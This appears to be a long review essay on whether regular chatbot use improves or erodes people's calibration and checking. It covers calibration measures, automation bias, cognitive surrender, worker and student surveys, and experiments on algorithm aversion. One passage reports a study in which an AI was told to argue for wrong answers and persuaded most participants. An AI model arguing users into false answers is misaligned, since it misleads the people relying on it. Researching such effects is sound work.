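# Does regular use of fallible AI make people's confidence more or less accurate?

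## What calibration means when an AI supplies the answer

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and gets about 80 of them right is well calibrated. Psychologists have collected confidence ratings since the early days of their discipline, and they typically find that people are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their ratings imply (Fleming and Lau, *How to measure metacognition*, 2014).

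Most of that work concerned people answering questions themselves. A chatbot instead supplies the answer, which is usually right but occasionally wrong, and is written in the same fluent style either way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance.

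Researchers disagree about how regular use affects people's calibration and their habit of checking. Some expect both to decline. Others expect people who run into errors to become better judges, and still others think checking less is the sensible response to better AI. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same word for different measurements.

### From confidence ratings to numbers

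The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus average accuracy, where a positive difference is overconfidence and a negative difference is underconfidence. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* explains that experimenters can measure confidence by asking participants for a rating after every answer or by asking them once, at the end, what share of the answers was right.

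Asking people to estimate their total score once, at the end, is easy but loses a lot of information. People who overrate their score may tend to give high ratings, or they may be unable to tell their good answers from their bad ones. Fleming and Lau point out that one overall rating cannot distinguish these two explanations. The difference matters a great deal when an AI is involved, because a person who knows which answers are doubtful can check them.

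Even with a rating for every answer, the subtraction can hide errors that cancel. Suppose someone claims 90% on twenty questions and gets 70% of them right, then claims 50% on twenty others and again gets 70% right. Overconfidence comes out at zero, although the person was 20 points off throughout. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the size of the miss in each group:

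Expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share right in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N the number of answers overall. The person above scores 0.20.

Discrimination is a separate ability from calibration. It means telling right answers from wrong ones, by giving the right ones higher confidence or accepting them more often. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

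The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

For each answer i, f is the stated confidence written as a probability, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = c̄(1 − c̄) + calibration term − resolution term

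The first term depends only on c̄, the overall share of right answers. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence group. The resolution term measures discrimination, which is how much accuracy differs between the groups.

In an example from Fleming and Lau, a woman answers 60% of a quiz correctly. She gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Her Brier score is 0.262, which is worse than the 0.240 of someone who also gets 60% right but gives 60% confidence to every answer and so has no overconfidence. But the woman's AUC is a perfect 1. She could find all her mistakes by rechecking the answers she rated below 85%, while the other person's identical ratings give no indication of which answers to recheck.

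So confidence that is accurate on average can be fairly useless in practice, for machines as well as people. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes an AI model with well-calibrated confidence and a 25% error rate. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Brier score either. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge their own answers, the most accurate model was right 82.7% of the time, but another model had the best Brier score, 0.103. A single human tester nearly matched that score, at 0.105, despite being right only 70.5% of the time.

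Metacognitive accuracy covers both calibration and discrimination in judging one's own performance. Comparing it between people with and without AI can mislead. Discrimination scores such as AUC tend to rise when a task gets easier, and AI help changes how many answers people get right, so a change in AUC need not mean a change in self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau favour a measure called meta-d′, which estimates how much of the evidence behind a person's decisions also reaches their confidence ratings. It is divided by d′, the standard measure of task performance, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence doesn't reach the ratings.

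### Sure of what?

A person using a chatbot to work out a tax deduction can be right or wrong about at least three things: how well they would do alone, how likely the chatbot's answer is to be correct, and how likely the figure they finally enter on the form is to be correct. Being well calibrated about one of these doesn't guarantee being well calibrated about the others.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured only how well people judge an AI's answers. Participants read explanations written by three large language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), the systems behind chatbots, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants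 could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. In newer work with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. When participants initially disagreed with that answer, the AI persuaded them 81% of the time if the answer was right and 71% if it was wrong. The difference nearly vanished among people who had been only 50% sure of their own answer.

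Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overrated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have taken. Koch suggests more broadly that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce. That is a decent guide when they work without tools, but with AI a novice's essay can look like an expert's. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so this account of how people confuse their ability with the quality of their output is a hypothesis, though some experiments support parts of it.

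Calibration also depends on whether people are predicting their assisted performance, with the AI available, or their unassisted performance afterwards. A student may correctly expect 90% on homework done with a chatbot, then wrongly expect a similar score on an exam without one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support that is unavailable in the test. To study this, experimenters have to ask people to predict their scores on the unassisted test, and compare their actual scores with those of people who practised without the AI.

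### A hundred questions

Reliance means adopting the AI's answer or acting on it. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user accepts 76 (95%) of the 80 right answers and rejects the other 4, getting those questions wrong. The user also accepts 14 (70%) of the 20 wrong answers and replaces the other 6, getting 3 of those questions right. The user ends up with 79 correct answers. If the user's average confidence in the final answers is 90%, the user is overconfident by 11 percentage points.

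Suppose a sceptic accepts 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is 25 points, as before, so by that measure the sceptic is no better at telling good answers from bad. The sceptic's score is 60 plus 5, or 65.

| Person | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Gap | Correct out of 100 | Overconfidence at 90% average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
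| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| The user | 95% | 70% | 25 | 79 | 11 |
| The sceptic | 75% | 50% | 25 | 65 | 25 |
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 100 | 90 | 0 |

General distrust is therefore not the same as better calibration. The sceptic could fix the overconfidence by claiming only 65% confidence, but would still get only 65 answers right. Rejecting the AI's wrong answers in particular would raise that number.

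As the bottom row shows, the user's 90% confidence would be justified only if they caught every error and rejected no right answers. The user might know that this AI is right 80% of the time and still be overconfident because they assume their own review catches its errors.

Whether a way of checking improves the score depends on the AI as well as on the person. In the top row, the user who does some filtering scores one point lower than the person who accepts everything, because rejecting 6 wrong answers gained 3 points and rejecting 4 right ones lost 4. With an AI this accurate, and replacements for wrong answers that are right only half the time, rejecting raises the score only if the person rejects wrong answers at more than eight times the rate of right ones. This user rejects them at six times the rate. If the AI were right on only 50 questions, the same habits would give a score of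 55, which is 5 points higher than accepting everything.

Ordinary data on AI use are hard to interpret because following a good adviser is usually rational. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by asking about small visual details in films, on which their AI was almost always wrong. In one of their experiments, among participants with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. If one reads the ratings as percentages, overconfidence rose from about 2 points to about 66. Judgment suspension, or declining to answer when one doesn't know enough, fell from 17% of answers to 1%. Because the questions were chosen to defeat the AI, these figures show how far confidence can exceed accuracy, but not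 how often it does.

Acceptance rates can overstate reliance, because a person who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject and found that 20 had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. This order lets researchers count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong. Neither final accuracy, which 16 of the studies reported, nor the rate of agreement can identify these cases. The drawback is that answering first makes people think before they see the advice, which people who open a chatbot often haven't done.

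### Automation bias, complacency and offloading

Automation bias, which predates chatbots, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into the standard categories of errors of commission and errors of omission.

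A traveller makes an error of commission by accepting a chatbot's claim that a ticket is valid on the express train and boarding, even though the ticket shows that it isn't. A tenant makes an error of omission by signing a lease after asking a chatbot to point out anything unusual in it. The chatbot lists two harmless clauses but leaves out the automatic renewal, which the tenant would have noticed on a careful reading.

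Researchers can easily overlook omissions because the user hasn't accepted a false statement. They can find them by comparing users with people who had no machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made this comparison for software that warns of prescribing mistakes, a technology that predates chatbots. When the software failed to give a warning, its users missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than a control group without it. Correct software cut errors by 58.8% and incorrect software raised them by 86.6%, so the same tool can appear helpful or harmful depending on which cases a study includes.

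Complacency is putting less effort into checking an automated system than its reliability and the stakes call for. An office worker who has had forty good spreadsheet formulas from a chatbot and pastes the next one into the payroll without testing it is complacent, even if the formula works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. A good track record is therefore one of the conditions under which people tend to miss errors, even though it is also the best reason to check less.

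Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to do part of one's remembering or reasoning, such as writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot to convert a recipe from cups to grams. It does not by definition involve error or loss of skill, although van Zyl worries about loss of skill. A person can offload a calculation and then check it. The researchers Shaw and Nave call the extreme form cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with almost no thought of their own.

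### Why trust, reliance and checking come apart

Researchers can't simply ask people whether they trust AI, because trust is an attitude, while reliance and verification are two separate behaviours. Verification involves steps such as opening a source, recomputing a figure or asking someone else.

People who trust an AI more tend to follow its advice more often, but the link is only moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report lower trust; one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation doesn't establish whether the low trust came before the checking, since checking can also turn up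 errors that lower trust.

Jones and colleagues found a starker gap between how people rated an AI and whether they followed its advice. Their AI argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. On a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, participants still followed its advice 61% of the time, yet in the final survey they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. One reason may be that they had little else to go on. Convenience can also lead people to use an AI they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway, one of them because it was the only option at two in the morning.

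Whether people check an answer depends on more than their confidence in it. An accountant may trust a chatbot's sums but recompute them because the client's money is at stake. Someone else may doubt an answer but not check it because that would take an hour. Checking is also hard for researchers to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs record what users type next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions mostly unobserved. A user who closes the chat and phones a pharmacist looks the same in the log as one who accepts the answer without checking.

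These terms divide the main question into three. As people use a fallible AI for weeks and months, does their confidence in their own answers, the AI's answers and the joint answers move closer to the share that are right, or further from it? Does the gap widen between how often they accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones? And if they check less, does their checking fall faster than the AI's improving reliability and the effort of checking would justify? To answer all three, an experiment would have to follow the same people over months, score every answer against the truth, record the checks they make outside the chat, and test them at the end without the AI. Most studies are much smaller. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored how reliance develops over time, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, repeated use meant five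 short conversations in a single sitting.

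## The view that regular use erodes calibration

People who hold this view argue that a mostly reliable AI makes its users more confident while weakening the habits that would show them when their confidence is misplaced. Few of them use the word "calibration". Engineers and psychologists first made the argument about people supervising machines in factories and aircraft, and researchers now apply it to chatbot users' reflection and critical thinking.

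People who hold this view give five reasons. Fluent text feels true. When an answer arrives at once, people don't struggle with the question, so they don't notice that they didn't know the answer. People mistake the AI's help for their own ability. The skills they need to check its answers fade without practice. After a long run of correct answers, they pay less attention. The arguments about skill and attention are decades older than chatbots.

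### Operators with little to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft whose designers had automated whatever they could. This left operators to check that the automatic system worked and to take over when it didn't.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and unused skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and undershoots the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether readings that look wrong come from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control,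 which later generations would not have.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator has no better standard by which to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so seldom get to practise.

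Similarly, a lawyer who has an AI summarise every contract gets less practice at reading contracts, and needs that practice to spot a bad summary. The comparison is loose in places, because a chatbot user asks a question and reads the reply rather than watching a quiet dial for hours. *Ironies of Automation* is also a short argument based on other people's studies, so it gives reasons to expect a decline but doesn't measure one.

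Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automated systems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, but the review explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, people can miss a machine's error without having decided to trust the machine, because their attention was elsewhere. A lawyer who skims an AI summary between phone calls may sincerely believe that they reviewed it, and so be more confident in it than such a brief check justifies.

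### Why an AI's answer feels right

Unlike control panels, chatbots write fluent prose, and psychologists have long found that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) gives an economic reason why generative AI makes this habit risky. Polished writing used to take effort, so it was some evidence of care, but an AI can produce it with almost no effort whether or not the content is true. In an experiment with 81 participants, fluent false passages received an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. The participants showed no sign of rating the true passages higher, though a sample of that size can't establish that people rate the two kinds equally.

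AI rewriting can also make a text more convincing without adding any evidence. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI to another and asked readers how appropriate each text's level of confidence was. The average rating rose from 3.72 for the original to 4.74 for the final version of a cautiously worded text, and from 3.65 to 4.41 for an assertive one. Readers' intentions to act did not clearly rise with these ratings, so a more authoritative tone may affect impressions more than decisions.

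Fluency can also raise people's confidence in their own work. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when the draft came from an AI, and most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable the editors found the draft. But when the editors didn't know who had written the draft, reviewers were no more likely to accept the abstracts that had started as AI text.

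In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu and Jobanputra (2025) varied how detailed and how confident an AI's responses were in an experiment with 304 people. Beliefs changed most when the responses were detailed and expressed medium confidence. An AI that expresses moderate doubt may therefore be more persuasive than one that expresses none, so removing overconfident language would not necessarily make users more careful.

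On this view, seeing an AI's answer first can also keep people from noticing what they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who tries to work out a tax deduction alone will probably get stuck and realize they should look something up, or at least be less sure. If a chatbot answers first, they may never reach the step where they would have got stuck. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which secondary school students who relied on AI-generated notes found comprehension tasks easier and put in less effort than classmates who wrote their own notes, but remembered less.

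Without that sense of difficulty, people may easily mistake the AI's help for their own competence. Koch suggests that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, which would explain the mistake. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite work by Prather and colleagues on programming students who used AI. The students reported higher confidence and finished faster, but had trouble debugging their programs, explaining their own solutions and adapting when the AI's suggestions failed.

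These three mechanisms can mislead a first-time user as much as a daily one. On their own, they predict overconfidence with AI, but not that calibration gets worse with use. That stronger claim requires an effect that builds up over time. Choudhuri and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem with a student who, through routine use, becomes generally unwilling to reflect. The effects most likely to build up are changes in skill, attention, and the habit of asking the AI before trying.

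Fading skill damages calibration only if people fail to notice it. Someone who knows their mental arithmetic has gotten worse can be less confident in it. Defenders of the erosion view reply that people usually won't notice while they still have AI to help them. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the loss as invisible until the moment it matters, such as a client meeting with no AI to consult.

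### AI as a third system of thought

Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. People usually start with System 1 and bring in System 2 when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add AI as System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that people can consult before, after or instead of thinking for themselves.

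Deliberation depends on a feeling that something doesn't fit. A fast, fluent AI answer can arrive before a person has formed an intuition it could conflict with, and it can make deliberation seem unnecessary. Human experts tend to qualify their advice and occasionally admit ignorance, which prompts the listener to evaluate what they say. In the Wharton article, Shaw says AI gives few such signs of doubt.

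Shaw and Nave describe several ways to get from a question to an answer. The table shows five of them, using the example of a person deciding whether they can afford a loan.

| Route | Order of thinking | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | The monthly payment looks small, so the person signs |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | The total seems odd, so the person works through the budget |
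| Cognitive offloading | Systems 1 and 2, then System 3, then back | The person sets up the budget, has the AI do the sums and judges the result |
| Cognitive surrender | A moment of System 1, then System 3 | The person asks the AI whether the loan is affordable and adopts its verdict |
| Autopilot | System 3 alone | The person takes the AI's choice without considering the question |

People may also mix these routes, either by verifying the AI's answer before adopting it or by adopting it and making up a justification afterwards. Offloading differs from surrender in whether the person keeps control of the reasoning or the AI's judgment replaces it, regardless of how much the AI helps. Someone can offload a thousand calculations and still decide what the results mean, or surrender on a single yes-or-no question.

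Surrender also differs from automation bias. Researchers identify automation bias by the errors it causes, but a person can surrender to an AI that is right. Shaw and Nave think surrender is more likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task, trust AI a lot or want to avoid effort. They also accept that deferring to an AI may be "adaptive or even optimal" when it is statistically better than the person.

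They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred to a chatbot. People who know they are repeating its answer can base their confidence on its track record. But if they think they reasoned their way to the answer, they may become overconfident because they also trust their own reasoning, which played almost no part.

The definition is hard to apply from outside because it depends on what the person is thinking. Someone who reads an AI's explanation closely and finds it convincing submits the same answer as someone who copies it without reading the explanation. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to an AI raised participants' confidence although about half of its answers were wrong. They infer surrender largely from participants' accuracy rising and falling with the AI's, but careful readers who were persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer could have produced some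 of the same pattern. The theory also predicts that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, which would be a more direct sign that they hadn't thought about the answer.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained in mathematics when calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not. It argues that the older tools left the reasoning to the student. That explanation fits the results, but it is inferred from patterns in learning, and other differences between the tools could contribute.

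### What workers and students report

Two surveys are the main evidence that these habits occur together in ordinary life. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

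The workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. The more confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task, the less often they reported thinking critically. The coefficient was −0.69 on the log-odds scale, so each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds. For example, if a worker who rates the AI 2 out of 5 on a task has a 75% chance of reporting critical thinking, the chance at a rating of 4 would be about 43%, with everything else the same.

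Workers with more confidence in themselves, by contrast, reported more critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with about 30% higher odds of reporting it (a coefficient of 0.26), and each point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds (0.31). This complicates the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which AI makes people overconfident and they therefore stop checking. The self-confident workers may have known enough to find fault with the output, but Lee and colleagues did not measure skill objectively and note that self-confidence can be poorly calibrated.

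Whether people reported thinking critically was linked to whether they thought the AI could do the particular job, but had no detectable link to their general trust in generative AI. One worker who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional was sure it could and "just never thought about it". In the written answers, 83 participants gave trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much time to think about the results. Another 58 participants described trouble inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject.

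About a third of the participants, 114 people, described comparing AI output with other sources. One, a nurse, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against hospital guidelines. Participants usually reported that AI reduced their effort, but they did so least often for evaluation (55% of the examples where it applied, compared with 79% for comprehension). Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, which is less worrying than people ceasing to think.

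Press coverage was gloomier. The headline of Berger (2025), *AI might already be warping our brains*, attributed a warning about judgment left "atrophied and unprepared" to the new study. In the paper, those words summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument. The survey did not measure whether anyone's judgment had deteriorated.

In a later blog post about the findings, Microsoft Research said that people may review output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That sounds like a sensible use of effort, but Lee and colleagues address this in the paper with Bainbridge's argument about practice. Checking a routine email may not be worthwhile for the email's sake, but a person who thinks critically only about important documents may be out of practice when one arrives. This argument depends on whether checking small things maintains the ability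 to check large ones, which the survey did not test.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked about general habits instead of particular tasks. Between April and June 2025 they surveyed STEM students at five North American universities, and kept 299 of 392 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. Students rated their trust in generative AI and how routinely they used it in coursework. They also rated themselves on three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and critical thinking.

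Students who used AI more tended to report weaker thinking habits. Each additional standard deviation of routine use was associated with scores 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need for understanding. Trust predicted use, with a coefficient of 0.64, and in the statistical model heavier use accounted for nearly all of the link between trust and weaker habits. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because several of the printed confidence intervals don't match their coefficients. For example, the estimate for the need for understanding is negative, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34 and may be missing a minus sign.

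Reflection, the habit that dropped the most, is also the closest to calibration because it includes noticing gaps in one's own understanding. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students delegate work and lose some ability to do it alone, so they need the AI more and get even less practice. The researchers add that delegating may be a rational response to courses that reward quick results and have few immediate penalties for shallow work.

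Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and reported weaker habits. Experience didn't appear to weaken these links, which were statistically similar for students with more and less experience of AI, and for those earlier and later in their degrees. This is the survey's most direct challenge to the idea that people become careful users with experience. But the comparison relied on students' own ratings of their experience and split a modest sample in half, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

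### Whether use came first

The main objection to both surveys is that they asked people about themselves only once, so they cannot show that using AI caused the habits. Students who already disliked reflecting may have taken to AI because it let them avoid reflection. A heavy course load could also increase AI use and reduce reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed in their model that use affects habits, but the same correlations could arise if habits affected use.

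The workers surveyed may also have been confident in the AI on the tasks it does well, such as correcting grammar, and thought less about those tasks because there were fewer errors to catch. Neither survey scored the AI's answers for accuracy or compared people's confidence with their results, so neither shows whether people were overconfident, or whether they skipped checks out of complacency or for good reason.

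Self-reports also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort at critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's response. To make sure everyone understood the term, they also showed participants examples of critical thinking before the questions, which may have led people to recognise more of it in their own work.

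Lee and colleagues write that their analysis "does not establish causation", and recommend tests of actual performance, recordings of people thinking aloud and studies that follow users over time. Choudhuri and colleagues also say that they report associations, although they often write of effects. They defend their results by saying that they used validated questionnaires, screened out careless answers and checked that the single-survey format had not produced the correlations. They add that the results form a consistent pattern that agrees with established theory.

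Those precautions make it more likely that the students' answers can be taken at face value, but they don't establish whether heavy AI use came before or after the habits associated with it. Agreement with theory is weak support here because the researchers used the same theories to choose their hypotheses. A theory of mental effort would also fit students who turn to AI because they already avoid effort. The mechanisms give good reasons to expect erosion, and in the surveys, heavy use, high confidence in AI and less reported reflection tend to occur together. To show that use causes erosion, even a study that followed the same people over months would need a comparison group that had used AI less for reasons unrelated to their confidence in it or their tendency to reflect.

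## The view that meeting errors teaches people to check

People who use an AI every day see it fail. A programmer runs the code it wrote and gets an error message, or a cook follows the AI's measurement conversion and the cake doesn't rise. Some people expect these experiences to correct the overconfidence that fluent answers encourage. Each error a user notices is evidence about where the AI goes wrong, so a user who has noticed enough errors should know when to check.

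Errors can teach users to check only if users notice them, connect them with a kind of question instead of dismissing them as flukes, and check more carefully when similar questions come up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing two book titles might look up every title it gives from then on, but still use its recipe conversions without checking them. That person has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with little extra effort.

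Regular users get many errors to learn from. Bainbridge's operators seldom saw their equipment fail, but a person who asks a chatbot thirty questions a day, and gets a wrong answer to one in twenty, receives about 45 wrong answers a month. Even if they discover only a few of these, they gain a lot of experience with the AI's errors within a year. On this view, newcomers are most at risk, and heavy users should become the best judges of what an AI can do.

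Most of the relevant experiments are older than chatbots. They show that people respond to a machine's mistakes, but often not in a way that supports this view.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money from forecasts made by a person or by a statistical model. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants began with 15 practice rounds in which they saw the model's forecast and then the student's true result. Others made their own forecasts before seeing the results, did both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

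The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, participants who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human practice forecasts had seen the model do better. Even those who had seen it do better were less likely to choose it than participants who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

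The confidence ratings moved in the wrong direction too. In the first experiment, participants who skipped the practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70, correctly ranking the model higher. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average, had hardly affected their confidence in themselves. In another task, participants predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were about twice the size of the model's, but seeing the model's forecasts still made them less likely to choose it.

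So people noticed the errors, at least when they saw the true result straight after each forecast, and 10 or 15 rounds were enough to change their behaviour. But they then relied on the model too little, which cost them money. They also had to pick one forecaster for all the remaining rounds, so they couldn't learn the more useful habit of using the model for the students it predicted well and their own judgment for the rest.

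*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to this work, reports that the aversion disappeared when the AI's errors in the feedback were smaller. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people respond to the size of an error as well as to the fact that a machine made it.

### Learning which part of a system fails

An experiment with a simulated spacecraft is better evidence for the learning argument. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes how 24 engineering students supervised the craft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its output by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

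The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected faults.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students with that experience had also checked the readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the groups performed similarly: 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group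 failed to notice it. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned from one missed alarm to check the aid more carefully.

For the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed alarms did no better. They hadn't been checking the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others, and on average students looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm one. In automation bias terms, the training reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission.

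Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that produced the opposite pattern. Students who received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was sounding.

The two experiments suggest, as the learning argument predicts, that people can learn where a machine fails without becoming suspicious of everything it does. This also means that people may need to experience each kind of failure separately. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a quotation may start checking quotations, but that gives them no particular reason to check its summaries for omissions. People who design modern training programmes that plant errors in an AI's answers therefore also have to decide which kinds of error to include.

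Checking more would not have helped everyone, since about 20% of the students who ordered the wrong repair had already looked at every reading that could have shown them the diagnosis was wrong. Each group also had only about a dozen people, so two or three of them could have changed the percentages substantially, though the difference at the first missed alarm was too large to attribute easily to chance.

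Two years later, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, even among experts. The spacecraft results are consistent with this. A warning and practice with an aid that worked did little for the students. Practice with an aid that failed helped with one kind of error, but 18% of the students who had it still missed the silent fault.

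### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Participants in both sets of experiments found out the right answers, but chatbot users often don't. The learning argument would be much stronger if people could tell how good an adviser is without knowing the right answers, and research on human advice suggests that they sometimes can.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute to people knowing their own reasons but not the adviser's. Participants quickly judged an adviser's quality, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

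Jones and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can adapt to an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses are much less accurate than their own. In that case, people presumably notice that the advice looks implausible. Someone who knows roughly when the railways were built will doubt an adviser who is off by a century. *Psychology of advisor choice* cites the same work for the less surprising point that people learn about advisers when they get objective feedback.

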